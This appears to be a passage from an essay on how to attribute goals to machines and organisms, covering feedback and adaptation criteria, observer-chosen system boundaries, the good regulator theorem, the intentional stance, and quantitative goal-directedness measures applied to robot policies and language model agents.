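A defender of functional criteria can reply that a goal works the same way wherever it came from. If a robot compares its situation with a target, corrects its errors and finds another route around an obstacle, the target explains the robot's behaviour. To predict whether the arm will follow the can when someone moves it, an engineer does not need to know who asked for the can. Functional criteria also classify a factory-made thermostat and an accidental copy of it the same way.

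Ferreira takes a similar position on autonomy. He classifies an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. An agent without one is autonomous "even if its goals originally came from outside", and even if someone owns it and can switch it off. His theory covers who has authority over the agent and does not require its goals to contribute to its survival.

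The views differ on the robot that keeps stacking boxes in an abandoned warehouse. On the functional account, stacking is still its goal because it picks up every box that falls. On Ferreira's account, it may have become autonomous if the company's mandate has lapsed. On Jonas's, it no longer serves anyone's purpose, though it once served the company's.

The functional reply shows that the robot's behaviour is directed at an end. It does less to answer Jonas's question of whether anything is at stake for the robot, because it shows only that a target controls the robot's movements. Jonas has a harder time explaining why only survival can put something at stake. The habit-based account loosens that restriction, but if a web of habits can ground a norm, it is less obvious why a sufficiently complex web of learned behaviours in a machine could not.

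### The regress of goal-setting

Even if origin matters, it is not clear that any goal passes the test. The robot that practised stacking blocks used a formula that an engineer chose. This suggests a general argument against self-set goals:

1. A system sets a goal for itself only if some process inside it selects that goal.
2. The process selects by some standard, such as a reward, a reference value or a formula.
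3. If training or a designer fixed the standard, the goal really came from outside.
4. If the system selected the standard, it used a further standard to do so, and the same question arises again.
5. No system can have selected an endless series of standards, so no goal is self-set.

The argument would apply to people as well. Evolution gave them hunger, fear and an interest in other people, and their upbringing shaped much of the rest. A person who decides to become a doctor relies on standards that she did not create from scratch. The philosopher Galen Strawson uses a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for their actions, because nobody created the character from which they act. Someone who accepts that conclusion can apply it to robots too, but it then gives no reason to treat robots and people differently.

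Step 3 is the weak point if "self-set" is to distinguish some systems from others. A designer can fix a standard without choosing every goal that the standard will select. The engineer who wrote the learning-progress formula may not know what the robot is practising today, and two identical robots with different experiences may practise different things. A clock with a list of tasks for each hour also changes its target, but its designer chose every entry. The practising robot's choice depends on its own record of success, so its goals can correctly be called "self-set" even though its standard came from outside.

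The fact that engineers have intentions and evolution has none is not decisive either. Parents may raise a daughter to take over the family shop, and she may come to care about the shop for reasons of her own. Unlike the practising robot, she can usually reconsider the standards behind her goals. She can notice that the shop leaves no time for her friends and decide that friendship matters more. She relies on other inherited standards to make that judgement, but none of them has to stay fixed. The robot can switch from practising with blocks to practising with drawers, but it cannot decide that learning progress is a poor reason to practise. Similarly, the upper policy that selects the doorway cannot revise the reward for reaching the dock. These are differences of degree, and a machine that could revise more of its own standards would be closer to the human case.

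The hardest case remains a system that chooses its own final goal. If it chooses by a further standard, the goal looks like a means of satisfying that standard. Without one, the choice looks random, and a robot that picks its final goal at random is hardly more self-directed than one that takes orders. One solution is for a means to become an end, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called the functional autonomy of motives. His examples included a retired sailor who longs for the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living.

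An experimenter could test for something similar in the wheeled robot by moving its dock to the near side of the wall. If the robot still drove to the doorway first, it might have acquired a new goal, or it might be repeating a habit, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets that now made them feel ill. Blocking its usual path to the doorway would help distinguish the two, because a robot that found another way there would be doing more than repeating a movement.

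## How the verdict depends on the description

When a robot's planner sends its policy a command to open a drawer, opening the drawer is a self-set goal if the planner counts as part of the robot, and an outside instruction if it doesn't. The wiring and movement are the same in both cases. Only the *description* differs, meaning an observer's choice of system boundary, variables and candidate goal.

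### One arm, four boundaries

Suppose the can-sorting arm runs a learned policy whose training has ended. The policy gets new camera images as it works, and a language planner breaks the instruction "clear the table" into steps. An observer could draw the boundary around any of four systems. The smallest is the servo in the elbow, which consists of a motor, an angle sensor and a small controller.

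| System | Candidate goal | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Adapts to a miswired gripper or motor | Sets its own subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow servo | Elbow at the commanded angle | Yes | Yes, within the motor's strength | No | No |
| Policy with arm and camera | Can in the gripper | Yes, if it corrects for a moved can | Over a limited range | Usually not | No |
| Policy with planner | Clear table | Yes, if the planner checks each step | Over a wider range, since it can retry | Only if it has another way to grip | Yes |
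| Policy with training process | High success rate | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Usually, over many attempts | Yes, if training continues | Only if it picks tasks to practise |

The servo, like the motors of the replaying arm, passes the feedback criterion for its angle but not for the can. The planner adds recovery on a longer timescale, since it can command another attempt if the arm drops the can. If the gripper is miswired, however, the planner may keep commanding the same failing step.

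The verdict in the last row depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning on the faulty arm could correct the gripper command, but behaviour cloning would change nothing until people recorded new demonstrations. The system would then count as adapting only if it included those people, much as a thermostat counts as adapting only if its designers are included.

Two engineers may disagree about whether the arm adapts and both be right, because they are talking about different systems.

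### Finding the feedback loop

The feedback column assumes that an observer can tell where there is a loop. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, a 1970 conference paper printed in 1971, Wimsatt pointed out that neither side in the dispute over the 1943 essay had examined this assumption. Taylor, Scheffler and other critics attacked the essay's behaviourism and its use of "teleological", but accepted the concept of feedback on much the same intuitive grounds as the essay's defenders.

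A version of the heated room in continuous time shows why intuition may not be enough. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the room is above 20 °C, and let $u$ be the change in the heater's output from its usual level. With a suitable unit of time, the room follows

$$x' = -x + u$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. If the controller sets $u = -2x$, the result is $x' = -3x$. Someone who records only the temperature sees a deviation that shrinks at three times its own size per unit of time. A room with no thermostat and much draughtier walls would produce the same record. One could even call the heat loss a feedback loop, since a warmer room loses heat faster and therefore cools.

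Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, finds a negative feedback loop in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. As the water gets deeper, the pressure at the drain rises and water leaves faster, until the level stops rising. A model of the tub over a short period includes this loop, through which the depth regulates itself. Once the tub has settled, the outflow equals the inflow whatever the size of the drain, and a model of the settled tub contains no loop. Widening the drain therefore changes the outflow one minute later but not ten minutes later. Each model is correct for its own timescale. Weinberger also finds a stabilising loop in a pendulum, and concludes that negative feedback does not distinguish a steam engine's governor from simpler stabilising processes.

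An experimenter can still tell the two rooms apart by intervening. Cutting the wire from the thermometer slows the recovery in the first room from $-3x$ to $-x$, and the draughty room has no such wire. The claim that a system has feedback may be true of almost anything that settles down, but an experimenter can test the more specific claim that the feedback runs through the thermometer.

### The gas and the demon

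Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Touchette and Lloyd used to compare controllers, also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system is goal-directed if and only if its entropy falls. For example, if a football ends up in the goal wherever in the stadium it starts, many initial states lead to a few final ones. A single success is not enough, since a car that gets from one place to another once need not be self-driving. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the initial state cannot vanish, and the system's entropy can fall only if that information moves into something the observer has left out of the system.

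Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in which gas fills two chambers joined by a small door, and a demon opens the door only for molecules going from right to left. If there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, then moving them all to the left removes 100 bits of uncertainty about which side each molecule is on. By Samengo's criterion the gas is goal-directed, and its apparent goal is to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecules started. If the observer includes that memory in the system, the total entropy has not changed, and the system no longer counts as goal-directed.

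The example shows that entropy depends on the boundary, but it is less convincing as an account of goals. Uncertainty about the state of the room also falls as the room settles under a scripted heater, and the same is true of a marble settling in a bowl with friction. Samengo accepts that even a trivial local fall in entropy is enough to ascribe a goal, but Nagel wanted to avoid a criterion this broad. The criterion also excludes the bird of prey that always misses.

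For Samengo, the verdict depends on the system's behaviour as well as on the observer. Describing the gas as wanting to shrink is a simple way to predict its behaviour, but if the demon doesn't act on weekends, the predictions fail on those days. The observer then has a reason to redraw the system's boundary, or at least to add the day of the week to the description.

### One rule, many goals

Even with a fixed boundary, the goal remains open. Engineers often specify a goal as a cost to minimise, such as

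$$\int_0^\infty \left(q\,x^2 + r\,u^2\right)dt$$

where $q$ sets how much deviations from 20 °C matter and $r$ how much the heater's effort matters. If the rule is $u = -kx$, a deviation that starts at $x_0$ shrinks as $e^{-(1+k)t}$, and the total cost is

$$\frac{q + r k^2}{2(1+k)}\,x_0^2$$

The cost is lowest when $q/r = k^2 + 2k$, so the rule $u = -2x$ is optimal whenever $q/r = 8$. With $q = 8$, $r = 1$ and a starting deviation of 1 degree, the cost is 2.25 for $k = 1$, 2 for $k = 2$ and 2.125 for $k = 3$. If $q = 0$, deviations add nothing to the cost and the best choice is $k = 0$, which leaves the heater at its usual output. A failed controller that does the same is therefore also optimal for that goal.

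In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked which costs make a given feedback rule the best one. Engineers call this the inverse problem of optimal control, because the usual problem is to find the best rule for a given cost. The answer is not unique, since doubling both $q$ and $r$ leaves the best rule unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless, but the answer also depends on how quickly the room loses heat, which matters more. If the room follows $x' = -ax + u$, the condition becomes $q/r = k^2 + 2ak$. The same rule, $u = -2x$, then implies a ratio of 6 for a well-insulated room with $a = 0.5$ and 16 for a draughty one with $a = 3$. An observer who doesn't know what kind of room the controller was designed for cannot work out how much weight the design gives to warmth.

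There is a deeper ambiguity. In the original room, for any heater output that eventually brings the temperature back to 20 °C,

$$\int_0^\infty \left(8x^2 + u^2\right)dt = 2x_0^2 + \int_0^\infty (u + 2x)^2\,dt$$

The term $2x_0^2$ depends only on the starting temperature. The rest is zero if $u = -2x$ throughout and positive otherwise, so no rule of any form does better. But the right-hand side also describes a different goal, following the formula $u = -2x$. Both goals rank these courses of action in the same order, so the controller's behaviour in this room cannot show whether its goal is comfort with little control effort or following the formula.

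A change of room can distinguish the comfort goal from the formula. If the walls become draughty, with $a = 3$, the comfort goal with $q/r = 8$ requires $k \approx 1.12$, while the formula still gives $k = 2$. Under the adaptation criterion, a move to the lower value after the heater has run for a while in the draughty room would be evidence of the comfort goal.

Restricting the allowed costs also rules out some goals. Under the rule $u = 0.5x$, the heater adds heat when the room is already too warm, although the heat loss still brings the room back to 20 °C. This rule is optimal only if $q/r = -0.75, $ so that deviations count as a benefit. An observer who allows only costs with $q \ge 0$ and $r > 0$ therefore finds no goal that fits the rule.

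### Beliefs for a thermostat and a doorstop

The dependence on heat loss suggests that we might attribute to a controller beliefs about its surroundings as well as a goal. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that nothing can regulate a system well without also modelling it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the 1970 proof covers only some regulators. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive.

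A simple thermostat illustrates the theorem. It is either on or off, and temperatures are whole degrees. At each step, the room warms by 1 degree if the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches on at 19 °C or below, switches off at 21 °C or above, and stays as it is at 20 °C.

The *good set* contains every combination of thermostat state and temperature that counts as success. If any temperature from 19 to 21 °C is acceptable, the good set has six combinations. Two of them lead out of the set, because a thermostat that is on at 21 °C heats the room to 22 °C, and one that is off at 19 °C lets it cool to 18 °C. The other four form a cycle: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, then on at 19 again. These four are a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. A device is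 a good regulator if such a set exists.

The *belief map* assigns to each state of the thermostat the temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, its attributed belief is that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. When it is off, the belief is 20 or 21 °C. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the thermostat is on. Someone who shared its attributed belief, and knew that the heat was on, would expect 20 or 21 °C next.
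2. If the reading is 20, the thermostat stays on, and its belief is again "19 or 20". This is true but vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting.
3. If the reading is 21, the thermostat switches off, and its belief becomes "20 or 21", which is also true.
4. The same holds for any regulator. Because the system never leaves the regulating set, the belief that goes with its new state always includes the actual state of the environment.
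5. The regulating set lies inside the good set, so every attributed belief implies that the goal is being met.

The argument also works in reverse, from consistent beliefs of this kind to a regulating set. It assumes that time moves in steps and nothing happens at random.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one, unchanging belief: that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. The thermostat, with its two beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

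Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The observer chooses what to treat as the agent, what it is supposed to achieve and which regulating set to use. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a thermostat believes anything in the sense that a person does. But not every system is a good regulator under the theorem. If the thermostat is wired backwards, the room leaves the 19 to 21 °C range within three steps from any starting point, so no regulating set exists for that good set.

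### An interpretation for every system

Even this restriction disappears if an observer may choose the goal and the beliefs freely. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes goals and beliefs to the system by inventing an environment with a success signal that the system cannot detect. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The invented environment need not resemble the real one.

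Every system has a permissible attribution, because in an environment where success is impossible, all behaviours do equally well and each is therefore optimal. Such an attribution gives almost no information about the system.

The second concerns behaviour that a goal specifies uniquely, which means that it is the *only* optimal behaviour for that goal. This is possible for all deterministic systems and for no others:

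1. For a deterministic system, invent an environment in which success remains possible only while the system does exactly what it in fact does. Any other action ends all hope of success, so the actual behaviour is the only optimal one.
2. Now suppose that the wheeled device chooses between left and right by tossing a coin. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have if it always went left or always went right at that point.
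3. If one direction is better, tossing the coin is not optimal.
4. If both are equally good, going left every time is just as good as tossing the coin, so the coin toss is not the only optimal behaviour.

Many invented environments can uniquely specify the same behaviour, so a unique specification does not show that only one goal fits it. By this standard, a clock acts as if it believed that it would fail completely unless it struck twelve at noon. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because an observer cannot recognise agents by the fact that their behaviour is optimal for some goal. They add that limits on memory can change the result, since a system that cannot remember its past may do best by acting at random.

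An observer may also attribute strange beliefs to the arm. Suppose the arm lets go of a can above the bin while its camera is blocked, and there is a 90 per cent chance the can went in. If the goal is to succeed at least once, the arm's next action matters only if the can missed, so an optimal policy acts as if the can had missed. An observer can predict the same behaviour by saying either that the arm believes the can missed or that it believes the can is probably in the bin but gives no weight to a second success.

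### Relative, but arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make dependence on the observer a general principle. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted mostly from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer needs to make a separate choice to apply each one:

- **Boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, an example that Abel and colleagues take from the physicist Niels Bohr. For a learned policy, the boundary can run around the whole network or only its last few layers.
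- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over moves, but the movement comes from the ball and its operator. Whether the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
- **Goal.** A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. One can also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple ones.
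- **Adaptivity.** A policy's responses can change while its rule stays the same, as with the robot whose wheels locked. The observer has to decide which kind of change counts as adapting.

Together these choices form a *reference frame*, and Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. The examples support this well, but Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary.

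Which mountain ranks as the highest depends on where the measurement starts. Everest is the highest measured from sea level, but Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller if measured from its base on the ocean floor. Both statements are true, and were true before anyone had measured a mountain. There can also be a good reason to choose one starting point, as a pilot has for using sea level.

The four examples show that the choice of frame is "arbitrary" in the sense that the system does not dictate it. The stronger claim that no frame is better than any other would require a further argument, and Abel and colleagues suggest a reason to doubt it when they propose choosing between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. For example, a description of the can-sorting arm that leaves out the camera gives no reason to expect the arm to miss when someone covers the lens, so it is a worse description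 for anyone who wants to know what the arm will do.

Bedau points out that undiscovered organisms have goals. This is also compatible with the verdict depending on the frame, because a description can be true of a system that nobody has described. The boundary also matters in his own account, which treats a marble and bowl differently when they are part of an animal's organ of balance. But the observer does not choose whether the organ benefits the animal.

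### Real patterns and physical set points

Once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables, the candidate goal and the criterion, whether the system meets the criterion is usually a matter of fact. For example, the servo either returns the elbow to its commanded angle after a 10-newton push or it doesn't. This is a sound reply to the sceptic, but it gives trivial goals the same standing as useful ones, since it is also a fact that a rock's behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero.

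The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three stances that an observer can take towards a system. From the physical stance, the observer predicts a robot arm's behaviour from its currents, masses and forces. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the arm will work as its makers designed it to. From the *intentional stance*, the observer attributes beliefs and desires to the arm and works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Taking a stance is optional, but Dennett holds that the patterns that make it succeed are real. Virgo and colleagues agree, and so deny that the observer's choice is arbitrary.

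If the arm corrects for moved cans, an observer can use the description "it is going for the can" to predict where the gripper will end up after someone moves the can, without knowing any of the policy's billions of internal numbers. The description "it believes that it must act exactly as it does" is no help in predicting the arm's behaviour unless the observer already knows what the arm will do. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not rank one attribution above another. Numerical scores for goal attributions are meant to fill this gap.

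Some machines give the realist something more solid than a useful pattern, because the goal is part of their causal structure. Weinberger draws this line between two kinds of controller. A proportional controller responds only to the present error, as the simple feedback heater did with its rule $u = 1 + 0.5\,(20 - T)$. But the same rule can be written with other reference values:

$$1 + 0.5\,(20 - T) = 2 + 0.5\,(18 - T) = 0.5\,(22 - T)$$

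All three descriptions give the heater the same output at every temperature, so no test of its behaviour could show whether its reference value is 18, 20 or 22 °C. The room settles at 20 °C only when it is 10 °C outside. Similarly, an engine with a Watt governor settles at a lower speed under a heavier load. Weinberger finds nothing inside the governor that corresponds to a desired speed. He suggests describing it as a device that matches the supply of steam to the workload, a different goal from holding the speed constant.

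By contrast, the heater with the integral term returns the room to 20 °C in the cold too. If an engineer replaces 20 with 18 in its rule, the room settles at 18 °C. Weinberger concludes that an integral controller, unlike a proportional one, has to keep track of its set point internally.

This weakens the earlier defence of the feedback criterion, which placed a thermostat's goal in its reference value. The defence works for integral control, but it works for proportional control only if a separate part, such as a dial, holds the value. Even then, the part determines only what the controller compares with its measurement, so the case of the thermostat beside a hot lamp remains unresolved.

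### Are goal attributions literally true?

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about the goals of living things are factual, reflect a human bias or serve as useful fictions. He considers goals "heavily underdetermined" by behaviour. He also doubts that everything biologists have called goal-directed belongs to one natural kind. For example, knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help explain how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Such cases may share only the reaction they produce in people, who tend from an early age to see purposes even where there are none.

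Okasha thinks a realist's best option is to require an inner representation of the goal state, not necessarily conscious, that helps cause the behaviour. By this standard, an attribution can be false even when it fits the behaviour. *Portia* spiders, for example, make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way, as if they had planned a route. Experiments suggest that they follow a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines in view. They pass the test of plasticity because they reach the prey by different routes, but an explanation in terms of plans and beliefs would be wrong.

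Whether a learned robot policy literally has a goal is therefore partly an experimental question. Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 and found that information about a moved object's position influenced the arm. This is good evidence that the network represents where the object is, but it is not yet evidence that the network represents the goal state, in which the object is in the bin.

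Okasha is more positive about evolutionary biologists who describe an organism as an agent pursuing survival and reproduction. This description is often literally false, since a honeybee does not want the queen's offspring to thrive. But it captures a real pattern if the organism's traits mostly serve one end, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. Every evening it climbs to the tip of a blade of grass and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the parasite complete its life cycle, while the ant's foraging still serves the ant, so a biologist who treats the infected ant as a single agent will misunderstand what it does.

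π0.5 may have a similar disunity, since two routes through its network can steer the arm towards different places. An observer who draws the boundary around the whole policy and attributes a single target to it will often predict the wrong reach.

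## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Suppose one observer describes π0.5 as trying to get the can, and another describes it as repeating a motion. Each description makes some movements more likely than others, so the observers can record the arm's movements and compare how probable each description made them. Several measures of goal-directedness quantify this kind of comparison. They differ mainly in which alternative explanation they compare with the goal.

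### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanation by a goal with explanation by a simple reactive rule. In its example, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* picks each move based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves give 24 contexts. The device class covers every way of assigning probabilities to the four moves in each context. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. The agent class averages over the four balloons and all possible error rates.

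Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent class gives to the observed moves, and $M_d$ the probability that the device class gives them. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the magenta balloon. An agent with that goal makes all ten with probability 1/11, averaged over error rates. The goal has a prior probability of 1/4, so $M_g$ is at least 1/44, or about 0.023. The device class accounts for each context separately. If the path involves five contexts, each occurring twice with the same move both times, every context contributes a factor of 1/10 and $M_d$ is 0.00001. The triangle is then almost certainly an agent. But if it moves along a straight corridor and the context never changes, $M_d$ is about 0.0035, and the probability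 of an agent could be as low as 0.87.

The table gives results for six paths. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a class assigns to the path, so lower surprise means a better explanation.

| Path | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
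| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Giving up on one balloon and going to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The long route to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's, because a reactive rule explains it even less well than a goal does. For the path with a change of goal, Orseau and colleagues used an agent class that allows such changes. If the class had not allowed them, the surprise under the agent hypothesis would have been 92.1, and the path would have been classified as a device's.

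The last row shows that the method only compares the two classes. Guessing every move with probability 1/4 gives a surprise of 138.6, lower than the surprise for either class. The probability of 0.92 for a device therefore means only that a reactive rule explains the random path slightly better than the agent class does, not that it explains the path well. The result also depends on what the classes contain. If the device class contained every possible computer program, some of those programs would plan routes to balloons, and the agent class's advantage could never exceed a fixed amount.

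Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights. The network can therefore count as an agent even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead. The same reasoning could apply to a robot policy with billions of weights, if the goal predicts the robot's movements.

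### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use pure chance as the rival. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, represents a candidate goal as a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that a system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Together these policies cover every level of competence at pursuing the goal, without further assumptions about how the system behaves. The score is the advantage of the best predictor among them over a uniform guess:

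$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\ln \pi'(D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $\Pi_U$ is the set of maximally random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $n_D$ is the number of options and $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that $\pi'$ gives to the option the system chose.

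In their example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is on its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For a single decision, the maximally random policies choose the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how strongly the policy favours higher utility. The best predictor has $\beta = \ln 2$, which makes this probability 0.8. The score is then

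$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

A mouse that chooses at random scores zero because no prediction of a fair coin toss does better than assigning 50 per cent to each side. The score cannot fall below zero because the set $\Pi_U$ always includes the uniformly random policy.

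The reason is different for a goal that the mouse cannot affect, such as rain tomorrow. Whatever the mouse does, the average utility is the same. Only one level is achievable, and the most random way to achieve it is to choose uniformly. The uniform policy is therefore the only member of $\Pi_U$, and its advantage over a uniform guess is zero even if the mouse always goes left. (The rock that blocks a pipe scores zero because it has only one option, and $\ln 1 = 0$.)

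An observer who does not know a system's goal can score its behaviour against a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class must exclude preferences about the actions themselves. Otherwise, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

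A low score may mean little interest in a goal or little ability to reach it. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time could have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's result with the best it could do given its measured abilities:

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

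In one of their tasks, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The model scores 0.5 if its towers average 16 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and its measuring skill would allow 17 cm. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

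### A script with a perfect score

All these scores depend on the situations in which the observer watches the system. If a part always lies to the left of a robot arm, a script that moves the arm left scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the part, the same as a controller that locates the part with a camera. Yet the script meets neither the feedback nor the adaptation criterion.

If the part lies on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, the script moves towards it half the time. The goal then predicts the script's movements no better than a coin toss, so the script's score drops to zero. The camera-guided controller still scores 0.69.

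The comparison between agents and devices has the same weakness, and adding scripts to the device class would not remove it. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, scripts of ten moves. If all of them are equally likely beforehand, the optimal script has a probability of about one in a million, far below the 1/44 that the agent class gives, so the comparison would still favour the agent class. That result is not exactly a mistake, since an engineer probably chose the script because it reaches the part. The goal explains why the arm has this script, but it does not predict what the arm will do when the part is somewhere else.

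MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour only in the situations tested, and suggest applying it after interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*. They also criticise that paper's method for requiring the observer to label some variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, its procedure finds an agent only when these labels are included, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. MEG requires varied trials but no such labels.

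The measures and the control criteria can also give different results for a system that keeps failing. MEG gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score, 0.69, as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give the mouse that avoids the cheese −0.69. Under this version, a chick in Hershberger's alley that always chased the retreating food would also score −0.69 for obtaining food, as though it were avoiding the food, although it was probably still trying to reach it.

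### Reading goals from inside a network

A researcher with access to a network's internal activity has more evidence than its behaviour alone. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), an early attempt, defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies produced in each way. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having been produced by optimisation, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small artificial environments, policies with high ratios tended to keep more states within reach and to avoid actions that left them where they were.

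For language models, Xu and Rivera used a looser substitute. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with a training signal from either every word fragment in a text or only a few. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart by their internal activity, even on a second set of mathematics problems. But a sparse training signal is not a goal, so the classifier may have detected a trace of the training method unrelated to any goal the model has.

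Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and searched for its internal map of its surroundings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. In mazes, the figure was 66.6 per cent.

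Rotating, reflecting or transposing the map, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence against a memorised preference for one direction. The model fetched a key in every trial where a locked door blocked the way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key, which was now useless, in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of trials. The researchers suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the key a competing goal.

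They then trained *probes*, small networks that recover information from a model's internal activity. From the activity just before the model began to reason, a probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. A simpler linear probe reached 39.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.7 per cent for the first. The estimated positions of the model and the goal were within two squares of the truth on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the first probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

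The recovered maps can help distinguish a poor map from poor pursuit of the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the recovered one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is suggestive at best. There are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so some matches would occur by chance. The recovered maps also explained the moves less well overall, with 82.5 per cent of moves correct, compared with about 87 per cent on the real maps. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the recovered maps' score above that of the real ones, but it also allowed more moves to count as correct.

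*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that a probe can find information that the model does not use. This matters here because Arghal and colleagues had little success changing the model's moves by intervening on its internal activity. They replaced that activity with activity from a map where the model or the goal stood elsewhere. The moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the map itself or immediately before the answer. Replacing the activity in single layers at the points where the probes had read it had no effect.

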